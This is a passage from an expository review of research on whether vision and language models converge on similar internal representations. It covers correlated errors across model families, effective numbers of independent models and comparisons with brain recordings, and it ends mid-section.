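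Wu and colleagues found that models from the same family were more alike than models from different families. Using CKA or RSA, they found that the gap between the average similarity within families and between families was nearly four times the typical spread of the scores. Even convolutional networks trained with labels could be distinguished from those trained without them. The gap was about half as large when they measured how well weighted sums of the values in one model's vectors predicted the values in another's. Different families may therefore contain much the same information in different arrangements, although a more flexible measure would also make real differences in information harder to detect.

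Wu and colleagues also combined seven measures into one score that strengthens relationships on which the measures agree. Using this score, convolutional networks trained without labels grouped with transformers trained without labels, not with convolutional networks trained on labels. Among models trained on labels, the two architectures formed separate groups. Networks trained to fill in hidden parts of an image complicated this pattern, since they also need no labels but grouped with hybrid designs. The combined score helps show which models are most alike, but it sharpens the groups, so the clean separation exaggerates how different they are.

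Architecture and training method both affect a network's representations, but neither has a clear effect on the network's average agreement with a large, mixed set of other networks.

### The answer depends on the photographs

These results depend on the probe set as well as the models. Two networks might represent household objects similarly but satellite images quite differently. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) tested 64 vision models on 23 probe sets, including everyday scenes, flowers, pets, aircraft, satellite images and medical images.

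They computed the CKA score of every pair of models on each probe set. Then, for each pair of probe sets, they calculated the correlation between the two lists of scores. Here is an invented example with three models.

| Pair of models | Pets | Flowers | Medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Every pair of models is less alike on flowers than on pets, but all the similarity scores fall by the same amount, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. On medical images, A and B go from the most similar pair to the least similar, and the correlation with pets is −0.84. Ciernik and colleagues use "consistency" to mean a high correlation. When consistency is high, a researcher could use one probe set to predict which models will be most alike on another.

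The ordering of model pairs carried over fairly well between probe sets, with an average correlation of 0.756, but the scores themselves varied. Aircraft and medical images were exceptions, giving orderings that matched few of the others. Some of the consistency may be an artefact of model width, since the team used uncalibrated CKA. The main differences between groups of models also appeared with RSA, so they are less likely to be an artefact.

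The training objective had the greatest influence on consistency. The ordering carried over best among the 20 models that had learned from images without labels or captions, and worst when one model in a pair had learned from labels and the other from captions. Convolutional networks and transformers were about equally consistent, and model size had a modest effect.

In this collection, though, the objective is confounded with the training data. None of the models trained with captions had learned from ImageNet, and only they had learned from the very largest datasets. Ciernik and colleagues checked their result with six reference networks, a convolutional network and a transformer for each of the three kinds of objective. All six were most consistent when paired with models trained without labels or captions. This check controlled for architecture and size but not for data. In the study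 by Wu and colleagues, however, all the models had the same training images, and the objective still made a difference.

The link between models' performance and the similarity of their representations also depended on the probe set. On flowers and pets, two models that performed about equally well usually had similar representations. On ImageNet the link was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain more clues, such as backgrounds, so networks can succeed in different ways. They conclude that whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds depends on the dataset. This is relevant to sociological bias because researchers who usually test models on the same few image collections could mistake agreement on those collections for agreement in general.

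### Do the two large studies conflict?

One team reports that no single design choice accounts for universality, and the other reports that the objective drives consistency. These findings don't conflict, because they concern different properties. Universality is how much a model shares with the others on one set of photographs, while consistency is whether the ordering of model pairs by similarity stays the same when the photographs change. In the invented example, every pair is less similar on flowers than on pets, yet consistency is perfect. Consistency could be high even if the models were all unlike one another.

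Training on scenes can affect consistency and universality differently. Ciernik and colleagues compared four convolutional designs trained on ImageNet with the same four trained only on photographs of places, and found that the networks trained on places were more consistent. Mahner and colleagues found, however, that training on places gave lower universality than training on varied objects. The narrower data may have led networks to a stable solution that differs from the one most models find.

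Results for models trained with captions are consistent with this pattern. Ciernik and colleagues found that these models were more similar to one another than the models in any other group were. Mahner and colleagues found that networks trained only with captions had somewhat lower universality than those trained on images alone, but the difference was not significant. Both results would follow if caption-trained models resemble one another but differ from other models.

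The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. Both find that architecture has little effect, with signs that what a network learns to do matters more. They disagree largely in their summaries, because the claim that no single choice explains universality rests partly on comparisons too small to detect the effect of the objective.

### Transformers and their rivals in language

Usama and Chang's comparison of language models included only transformers. State-space models such as Mamba are a useful contrast because they process text in order and compress the text so far into a fixed-size summary, much as older recurrent networks did.

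Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared two state-space models with transformers of the same size and found that the overall shape of the representations was very different. In the transformers, a single direction accounted for much of the variation between vectors, while in the state-space models the variation was spread over many directions.

Jamba2, a hybrid model, gives the most convincing evidence that the architecture causes vectors to concentrate along one direction. It has both attention layers, as in a transformer, and Mamba layers. The vectors became more concentrated after each attention layer, and the Mamba layers that followed gradually undid this. The training data and objective can't explain the alternation, because all the layers share them.

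At a finer scale, the two designs were much more alike. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz took 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from web text and found each token's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The neighbours overlapped heavily between transformers and state-space models at matching depths. The two designs' representations were also very similar for sentences about a single kind of fact, such as people's occupations, but much less similar for general text, even after the team rescaled the vectors so that no direction dominated. This resembles the pattern Gröger and colleagues found between vision and language models.

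The neighbour result may be partly trivial. A sample of ordinary text repeats common words many times, and any model that encodes the current word is likely to put those repeats close together. One transformer matched Mamba's neighbours after only 4% of its training, which is consistent with this explanation, but early agreement could also come from real patterns that are easy to learn.

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks a model's vectors into many features, few of which are active at once. The features of Mamba, a state space model, and Pythia, a transformer, did not differ systematically. The one difference in detail was that Pythia had separate features for various formatting oddities, while Mamba put unrelated oddities into the same "junk drawer" features. Nagaraj attributes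 this to Mamba's limited summary of the text, and describes the support for shared features as preliminary.

The models in these comparisons all learned by predicting what comes next in text that people wrote, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz deliberately chose models that divide text into tokens in the same way. The results show that swapping attention for another mechanism changes the overall geometry more than it changes which representations are neighbours. But they can't show what a model with a different objective or different text would do.

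### Is the agreement there before training?

Mahner and colleagues also tested 79 untrained networks, one for each distinct architecture in their set.

| Compared with the trained models | Average universality |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.030 |
| Raw pixels | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | 0.047 |
| Trained networks | 0.196 |

Untrained networks have almost nothing in common with trained ones on this measure, so the dimensions that trained models share come from learning rather than from their starting state.

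But when the team compared the untrained networks with one another, their average universality was 0.223, slightly higher than the trained models' average. The two averages come from different sets, so the small gap means little. Untrained networks can still agree with one another at least as much as trained ones do (Usama and Chang's results for language models also suggested this), but training replaces their agreement with a different kind.

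This rules out the version of the sociological explanation in which similar designs make trained models alike by giving them similar starting points, but similar training, images or goals could still make them alike. It also shows that a group of networks can share a good deal of structure that has little to do with what other networks would learn about the same objects.

### Factors that never vary

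Comparing groups can reveal the effect of a choice only if some models in the set made it differently. Suppose a model's universality is a sum:

universality = μ + architecture + objective + data + chance

Each named term is the amount a particular choice adds or takes away. The term μ includes the contribution of everything all the models share. When researchers subtract the average for transformers from the average for convolutional networks, μ cancels out. Suppose the average score of 0.196 consisted of 0.15 from the structure of the world and 0.046 from habits common to every laboratory. Every comparison in the study would be the same if those two figures were swapped.

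The robustness checks have the same limitation. When Mahner and colleagues recomputed universality with random fifths of their models, the ranking barely changed, which is good evidence that no small group of models drives the result. But each random fifth reflects the same common design choices as the full set, so this check can't show whether those choices drive the result.

Several such factors are constant, or nearly so, across the 162 models:

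- Every trained network learned by gradient descent. The set contains no evolved networks like the one behind the Picbreeder skull.
- The training images are overwhelmingly photographs that people took or collected, usually at human scale and in visible light, and often with an object of interest near the middle.
- People chose the categories. This affects even networks that never see a label, because the makers of ImageNet gathered its photographs to illustrate a list of named things. Captions bring in human categories through words.
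- The models are layered networks that suit parallel chips, and researchers thought them good enough to release.
- The test photographs also follow human categories, with 12 examples for each nameable object. A second test with more cluttered scenes gave a similar ranking of models, but it too used everyday objects.

Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their set is biased towards systems suited to "tasks that humans find useful" and may not represent all possible ways of seeing. Yet they suggest that universality is a general property of learned visual representations because it appears across diverse designs. The evidence supports that conclusion for the kinds of design in the set, but extending it to vision in general assumes that the factors these systems share don't matter.

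Some of these factors do vary a little, including the training task. Networks trained on tasks that require no human categories, such as removing noise from an image, scored about as low as untrained ones. Networks trained to recognize objects, the task that researchers set most often, scored much higher. We would expect this difference if a shared human goal produced much of the agreement. But the difference is also partly built into the measure, because a network trained on the most common kind of task is compared with more networks like itself. The universal dimensions might look quite different in a set made up mostly of networks trained to remove noise.

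However, networks that learned from images alone scored at least as high as those that also learned from captions. Image-only networks can also develop concept-like dimensions without anyone naming the concepts. This fits better with the explanation that models are alike because of the world they represent, although people still chose the photographs.

Mahner and colleagues also tested the effect of making models more human-like, using nine networks that other researchers had trained further to match human judgements of similarity. Universality rose in eight of the nine, from 0.203 to 0.258 on average, so these networks became more like the rest of the set. One would expect this if human-like aims had shaped the whole field, but it would also happen if people and networks had both picked up the structure of real objects. The team interprets a similar match with recordings from monkey brains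 as a sign of this shared real-world structure.

Varying architecture among standard designs, or swapping one huge web dataset for another, seems to change universality only slightly, so those choices are unlikely to be its main cause. This leaves fewer alternatives to the explanation that models agree because they learn from the same world. But the remaining candidates include everything no study has varied, such as gradient training and human photography as well as the world itself. Every model in the set learned from the same world, so these comparisons can't show whether the agreement comes from the world or from researchers' shared habits.

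## How many of the models being compared are independent?

Suppose somebody trains one model, makes 99 slightly altered copies and finds that all 100 place the beagle near the wolf. The copies add almost no evidence, because they would have agreed with the first model whatever it had learned. Many models in studies of convergence have sources in common, though they are rarely such close copies. The 162 vision models would count as 162 separate tests only if their results were independent of one another.

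### What models inherit

The most direct way for one model to depend on another is to inherit its weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Developers often fine-tune a published model, meaning they train it a little further. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces these relationships among about two million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work. The family tree of one IBM language model spanned five generations, and models in the same family had noticeably similar recorded traits.

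Developers who don't share weights may still train on the same web pages. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared what four families of language models wrote about the world's writing systems. The models made errors in the same directions, which the paper attributes to the web text they all learned from. But large language models usually share the transformer design and much of their training method, which could also explain the similar errors.

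A model can also learn from another model's answers, which is called distillation. Distillation can pass on mistakes along with knowledge, and developers don't always disclose it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a Google model and a model from the company Writer that both failed about 22% of 14,042 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, but such close agreement strongly suggests a common source.

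Code and training recipes spread more loosely. Spiro describes new architectures as inheriting parts from old ones through citation and code reuse. Researchers who change employers take similar knowledge with them, including what they learned from unpublished failed experiments. This inheritance is probably the hardest to trace because it leaves no record in the weights or the data.

### The effective number of models

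Suppose researchers measure something in each of *n* models and average the results. Each result has three parts: what models from any research tradition would show, a deviation that all *n* models share because of their common sources, and a deviation specific to that model. Adding models averages out the individual deviations but does not reduce the shared one.

Let *r* be the correlation between any two models' deviations, and σ² the variance of each. The variance of the average is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* independent results has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

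effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0, every model counts in full, and if *r* is 1, all the models together count as one. For any *r* above 0, the effective number of models cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many researchers add.

| Assumed *r* | 78 models | 162 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.97 | 9.47 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.24 | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.65 | 1.66 | 1.67 |

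With *r* = 0.3, the 78 models in Huh and colleagues' first experiment are equivalent to about 3.2 independent models, and the 162 in Mahner and colleagues' study to about 3.3.

These values of *r* are assumptions. Researchers can't infer *r* from a similarity score alone, because some of the similarity may come from the world, which would make independent models similar too. To estimate *r*, they need to know the right result.

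Pairwise scores are also dependent because pairs share models. Seventy-eight models form 3,003 pairs, but each model appears in 77 of them, so one odd model lowers 77 scores. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 703 pairs from 38 models. To estimate the uncertainty in their results, they repeatedly drew random sets of models rather than pairs, so that all of a model's scores were included or left out together. This accounts for the overlap between pairs but not for shared ancestry, since the models they drew might still be related.

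### Agreement beyond being right

Researchers can estimate shared deviations in language models because many tests come with answer keys. But raw agreement rises with accuracy even if the models have no common ancestry, because accurate models agree largely by being right. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If each had 50% accuracy, they would match on only 50%.

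In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) correct for this by dividing the excess agreement by the largest excess possible. If the two 90% models matched on 91% of questions, the score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

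One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Leaving out pairs from the same developer removes many cases of inherited weights, but one company can still fine-tune or distil another's model, and both can train on the same web pages.

Kim and colleagues measured agreement more simply, using only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one set of 12,032 questions, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random guessing. On the set of 14,042 questions, pairs from 71 models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33%. After the team adjusted for accuracy and other features, agreement in the larger group was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points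 higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked plausible. Unrelated models might also choose such an option.

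The answer key may also be wrong. If 3% of its answers are mistaken, two models that answer every question correctly will appear to make the same errors on that 3%. Better models make fewer real errors, so these false ones become a larger share of the total and raise the apparent agreement. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that later benchmarks inherit faulty answers from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions that both Goel's and Kim's teams used. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models answered 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them, every usable answer was the same and contradicted the key.

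Faulty answer keys don't fully explain why models' errors are correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models estimate quantities and found that their errors correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Removing the 5.5% of questions whose reference answers were flagged as suspect changed the average error by only about 5%.

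### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Models may also fail together because some questions are hard for any model. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using the same two sources of questions as Kim and colleagues, whose paper Garg also co-wrote. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that assigns each question a difficulty and each model an ability, then predicts which questions each model will answer correctly. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank greatly, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

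Goel and colleagues had concluded that question difficulty was not an important confounder, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Jo and colleagues' test is more demanding, since it estimates a separate difficulty for every question. But it estimates those difficulties from the models' own results, which Jo and colleagues show is a weakness.

The correlation between OpenAI's models almost disappeared when the comparison included only those models, because the method treated every failure the models shared as a sign of a hard question. It reappeared as models from other companies were added. The same happened with 40 random forests, programs that combine many decision trees, trained to predict people's incomes. The forests seemed unrelated until the comparison included other kinds of model.

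Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can make any pattern of right and wrong answers look as if independent models produced it. If every laboratory left Colombian law out of its training data, for example, questions about Colombian law would look difficult. The estimates of difficulty could therefore hide a habit that all laboratories share.

One solution is to measure difficulty without using models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.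 Adding more similar models could raise that number to at most about 2.6.

Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among sentence pairs that had divided people to a similar degree. If difficulty for people explained the correlation, it should have survived the shuffling, but it fell to 0.06. The models were therefore failing on the same sentence pairs, even though people didn't find those pairs unusually hard. Those pairs might still be hard for any machine, and Kohli sorted them into only three levels of difficulty, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of shared ancestry.

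Ten human labels on the same material were equivalent to about 5.8 independent ones. That figure probably overstates how independent people are, because Kohli drew the labels at random from the pooled answers, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

An average correlation can also miss failures that a whole group of models shares. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in one comparison failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A calculation based on pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Seventeen problems are few, and mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern. But if the excess is real, an effective number of independent models based on pairwise correlations overstates how often at least one model will answer correctly.

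### Shared errors across families

If models shared errors mainly because of inheritance within families, their errors should be much less correlated across families than within them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this using both the models' answers and their internal activity. They trained probes on 15 models from five families. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to judge whether a statement is true.

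| Errors compared | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Belonging to the same family makes a modest difference in every row. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family left seven models, which were still equivalent to just 1.93 independent ones.

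Belonging to the same family does seem to have a separate effect on how similar two models' results are. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) removed the effects of ability and difficulty from the results, then ranked 276 pairs of models by the remaining correlation. The top two were a pair of Phi models and a pair of Llama models.

Choosing models from different companies therefore doesn't make them independent. The correlation between model families might come from shared web text, distillation and training methods, or it might come from the questions themselves. These studies don't separate the two explanations.

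Gorbett and colleagues also found that the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' written answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). This result is the most relevant of these to the debate about representations, because it concerns what a simple classifier can extract from a model's internal activity. But it is a correlation between errors about statements, so it can't be used as the value of *r* for vision models' representations of photographs.

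### Similar writing

Open-ended writing has no answer key, so claims about its sameness need some other standard of comparison. A 2025 paper on the "Artificial Hivemind" reported that metaphors about time written by 25 language models formed just two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 50 responses from each. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses and weavers in 13.6%, and many rarer images also appeared.

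The original paper's baseline for similarity was answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. The new team instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the original threshold for close similarity. The original paper's same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Without human answers to the same prompts, nobody can tell how much of that excess is specific to language models.

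### Family trees

Biologists face a similar problem when two species share a feature. They build a family tree from other evidence, usually DNA, and see where the feature appears on it. Bats and birds both fly, but bats' closest relatives don't. The last common ancestor of bats and birds didn't either, so flight must have evolved separately in the two groups. The more than 1,400 bat species count as one origin of flight because they inherited it from a common ancestor.

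The same reasoning would count a hundred descendants of one Llama model as one case of a model learning to place beagles near wolves. It would also help show which of the repeated inventions in Spiro's catalogue were separate. But both uses require a reliable tree of descent.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, tried to build one by adapting a method from genetics. A prompt plays the part of a gene, and a model's continuation of it plays the part of a variant of that gene. They gave each model 128 unfinished lines of mathematics or computer code, asked for 32 continuations of each, and compared the first four characters. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the proportions of each continuation from two models, their similarity is

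*S* = Σ *P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ *P*₁² × Σ *P*₂²)

with sums over all prompts and continuations. The distance between the models is −log *S*. Suppose there is one prompt, which the first model continues with "then" 24 times and "thus" 8 times, while the second model uses each word 16 times. The similarity is 0.89 and the distance 0.11. A standard algorithm then turns the distances into a tree.

Yax and colleagues checked the method on five models descended from Mistral 7B. The models' developers had disclosed how they were related. With mathematical prompts, the method recovered the correct tree out of 105 possibilities. With code prompts, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place. When Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, most models grouped with their known families.

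The method helps identify close relatives but is less able to distinguish inheritance from convergence. It groups models by how similar their outputs are, so two unrelated models that had converged would also look related. The tree partly mixed the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families, and Yax and colleagues point out that several of these models were trained on versions of Common Crawl. Shared training data is a kind of shared ancestry, though not descent from a common model.

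Biologists reduce this problem by comparing stretches of DNA that have little effect on survival, where unrelated species are unlikely to arrive at the same sequence. The continuations in *PhyloLM* are apparently not neutral in this way. Yax and colleagues used the distances to predict benchmark scores for model families left out of the fitting, and the predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68. The distances must therefore reflect ability as well as descent. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) grouped 12 models by the commonsense questions they failed, and those groups also reflected both ability and training.

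A tree simplifies how models descend from one another. In the trees that biologists usually draw, ancestors are extinct and each branch has one parent. Mistral 7B is still in use alongside its descendants, but the algorithm places it at the tip of a branch, as if it were their cousin. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) allows models to be ancestors of others in the set, but assumes that each has only one parent and that no intermediate model is missing. A model that takes its weights from one source, its training text from another and its example answers from a third has several parents, so its ancestry has to be drawn as a network, and much of the information needed to do that is secret.

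Even a complete family tree of the models could show whether a feature arose once or many times only if the feature appeared after the branches separated. A feature that came from something nearly all current models share, such as gradient training, would appear on every branch, just as it would if every model had learned it separately from the world.

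## Are brains an independent check on the models?

Machine-learning researchers did not choose how human and monkey brains learn, and brains do not depend on the graphics cards used to train models. If a network and a brain organize the same photographs in similar ways, the similarity seems more likely to come from the world they both have to deal with than from researchers' habits.

This argument works better against some of those habits than others. Brains and models don't share chips or software, so chips and software are unlikely to be the only cause of a feature found in both. But human-like aims would make models resemble people as well as one another, so a match with human brains can't count as evidence against those aims as the cause.

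### Dimensions shared by models and brains

The most detailed evidence for the argument comes from *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025). The study used recordings from eight people who looked at photographs in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Chen and Bonner showed several sets of networks the 872 photographs that all eight people had seen.

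They split each layer's representation into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the representation varies along them. They gave each component two scores. Universality is how well a weighted sum of another network's activity predicts the component, taking the median over the other networks. Brain similarity is how well a weighted sum of a person's voxels predicts the component, averaged over the eight people. Both scores are correlations, calculated on photographs not used to fit the weights.

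| Set of networks | Components | Correlation between the two scores | After allowing for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 that differ only in their random start | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 with different architectures | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 trained on different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most components scored near zero on both measures. A small number scored high on both, and hardly any were brain-like but found in only a few networks. If a particular architecture or task made networks brain-like, it should have produced such components.

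The last column is needed because high-ranking components tend to be easier to predict from anything. If *r* is the correlation between the two scores, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with rank, the correlation that remains is

(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

For example, if *a* and *b* were both 0.67, a correlation of 0.61 would fall to 0.29. The prominence of the components therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the original relationship.

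The untrained networks have the highest correlation of all, so the correlation alone is no evidence that learning about the world made networks brain-like. Chen and Bonner rely instead on the brain-similarity scores themselves, which were much higher for the most universal components of trained networks than for those of untrained ones. In the layer before the output, the 100 most universal components of the networks trained on different tasks grouped photographs into people, sports, animals and food. The similarities between photographs, as measured by these components, had a correlation of 0.37 with the similarities between the photographs' captions, compared with 0.05 for untrained networks.

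Chen and Bonner next reduced each trained network to its ten most universal components, then to five. Its overall similarity to the brain, measured by RSA, barely changed or rose slightly. This suggests that shared components account for most of the measured similarity, but RSA may miss much of what the brain represents. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) reports that people share a visual code with a very large number of dimensions, and that methods focused on the most prominent ones miss most of the information.

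In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024) selected sentences and images on which models agreed strongly or weakly. They found that models matched brain responses better where the models agreed more. This extends the result to language. One complication is that some sentences and images may be clearer than others, so any two competent systems would agree on them more, whatever made them competent.

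Monkeys are a more independent check than people, because they don't take photographs or name categories. Mahner and colleagues found that models with higher universality were better at predicting brain recordings from two macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and human judgements of similarity (0.76), so human language is probably not the whole explanation. But macaques are closely related to us and have similar eyes, and the researchers showed them photographs of objects that people had chosen and named.

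### What makes a network more brain-like?

If models match brains because both represent the same world, a network's design should matter little, as long as the network is capable and has enough information. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) was the main early test. It compared 224 vision models, using 1.8 billion statistical fits to brain data. With other factors held constant, convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain responses almost equally well, and so did models trained with and without language. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

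Conwell and colleagues compared existing models, whose training collections could differ in size, subject and quality at once. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) set out to separate such factors in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*. They trained versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer from Meta that learns without labels, and varied the model's size, the length of its training and the type of images. They then compared the networks with fMRI recordings and with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows more precisely than fMRI when a response occurs.

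In the biggest model, which has 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), training about tripled the average correlation between predicted and actual fMRI responses, from 0.03 to 0.09. The average includes many voxels that the model predicts poorly. The correlation for the best voxel was 0.45, so the model accounted for about a fifth of the variation in that voxel's response.

Size had a much smaller effect. Across four versions, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters, the average rose only from 0.096 to 0.107. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.09, lower than all four, so either the two analyses aren't directly comparable or the benefit of size doesn't continue in larger models.

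To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three networks with 300 million parameters for the same number of steps, each on 10 million images. One learned from everyday photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. The everyday photographs were web images, street views and images from ImageNet. The study's earlier version, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), says the web images were public Instagram posts.

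All three networks became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on everyday photographs matched the brain best. It had the highest average correlation, and the order of its layers was closest to the brain's order of processing, in both space and time. The advantage appeared even in the first visual area of the cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges.

Both sides can cite this result. Satellite and cell images look nothing like a street or a kitchen, yet training a network on them still made it somewhat more like a human brain. Raugel and colleagues suggest that simple visual statistics common to many environments are enough for partial agreement in early visual areas. But the closest match required pictures of the places and things that people usually see and choose to photograph.

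The test favoured the network trained on everyday photographs because the people in the scanner were also looking at everyday photographs. A network trained only on images of cells had to represent dogs and bicycles for the first time. Raugel and colleagues recognize the problem and propose recording brain responses to images that are not centred on people. They also can't say whether the advantage comes from the photographs' typical colours and textures or from what the photographs show.

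The DINOv3 networks came to match early visual areas quickly, but matched the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, only after much more training. Areas that the networks matched later also tend to expand more between infancy and adulthood (correlation 0.88). DINOv3 was not designed to imitate child development, but much of this order might appear in any network that learns gradually, because networks usually learn simple features before complicated ones, and early visual areas represent simpler features.

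Other studies confirm that the choice of images and categories matters. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024) compared two network designs trained on different image collections. Networks trained on ImageNet's roughly one million images predicted neurons' responses better than networks trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images or on 400 million images with text from the web. Training on a larger sample of people's photographs therefore doesn't guarantee a closer match to the brain.

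In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (2024), researchers changed the categories that a network learned. A version trained further to favour animals had a correlation of 0.18 with activity in the front part of a brain area involved in recognizing objects. The correlation was 0.11 for a version that favoured other objects and 0.08 for the standard ImageNet network. All three are low, but the choice of categories affected the match.

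According to an abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* session (2024), networks have become worse models of brains and behaviour as their ImageNet scores have improved. It also reports that recent networks with human-level accuracy predict activity in the monkey object-recognition area no better than networks from a decade earlier. Larger DINOv3 networks were slightly more brain-like, but this doesn't refute the abstract's findings, because those networks shared one design and one training method, while both changed over the history of ImageNet.

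### How independent are the brains?

Ideas about brains influenced how machine-learning researchers designed networks. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) points out that the leading image networks of the time processed images in successive steps resembling the simple and complex cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in the visual system. One of those steps, which keeps only the strongest of several neighbouring responses, came from an early model of primate vision. Some of the resemblance between these networks and brains may therefore come from copying.

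Copying is probably not the main cause, though. Transformers are based less on the anatomy of vision than convolutional networks are, yet Conwell and colleagues found that the two predicted brain responses about equally well. Untrained networks match brains much less well than trained networks with the same architecture.

The shared images are a more serious problem. People point cameras at faces, pets, meals and views, usually from eye level, and human brains develop among the same things. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024), a network trained on ImageNet without labels developed units that responded selectively to faces, scenes and words. It developed very few for bodies, although extensive areas of the human brain represent them. The paper suggests that ImageNet may not contain enough variety in poses and social interactions.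 If so, both the similarities and the differences between a network and a brain depend partly on which photographs people collected.

Human brains also adapt to an environment that people have made. Learning to read changes the visual cortex, and long experience of cars or Pokémon characters apparently can too. *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026) studied 394 twins and found that representations in the brain were sensitive to the environment people grew up in, and less heritable than the layout of brain areas. A person in a scanner and a network trained on Instagram may both represent cars in detail because modern life is full of cars. The abundance of cars is a real cause outside both of them, but it is a fact about human societies as well as about the physical world.

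The studies also share brain data. Raugel and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset, as did Chen and Bonner, so the fMRI results in both studies come from the same eight people. The dataset's photographs show relatively few kinds of scene, and the participants kept their eyes fixed on the centre of each image. Anything unusual about these people or this way of viewing would affect both studies.

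Brains can become an even less independent check through selection, as with any benchmark, because neuroscientists rank networks by how well they predict brain activity and look for more brain-like ones. Researchers sometimes also adjust a network to match human judgements, as they did with nine of the models that Mahner and colleagues examined. This is less of a concern for the conventional networks that Chen and Bonner used, which came from computer-vision research.

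### Very different models can fit the same brain

A high brain score can also hide differences between models, because researchers usually fit a model to the brain before measuring the match. They choose a weight for each number in the model's vectors so that the weighted sum predicts a voxel's response.

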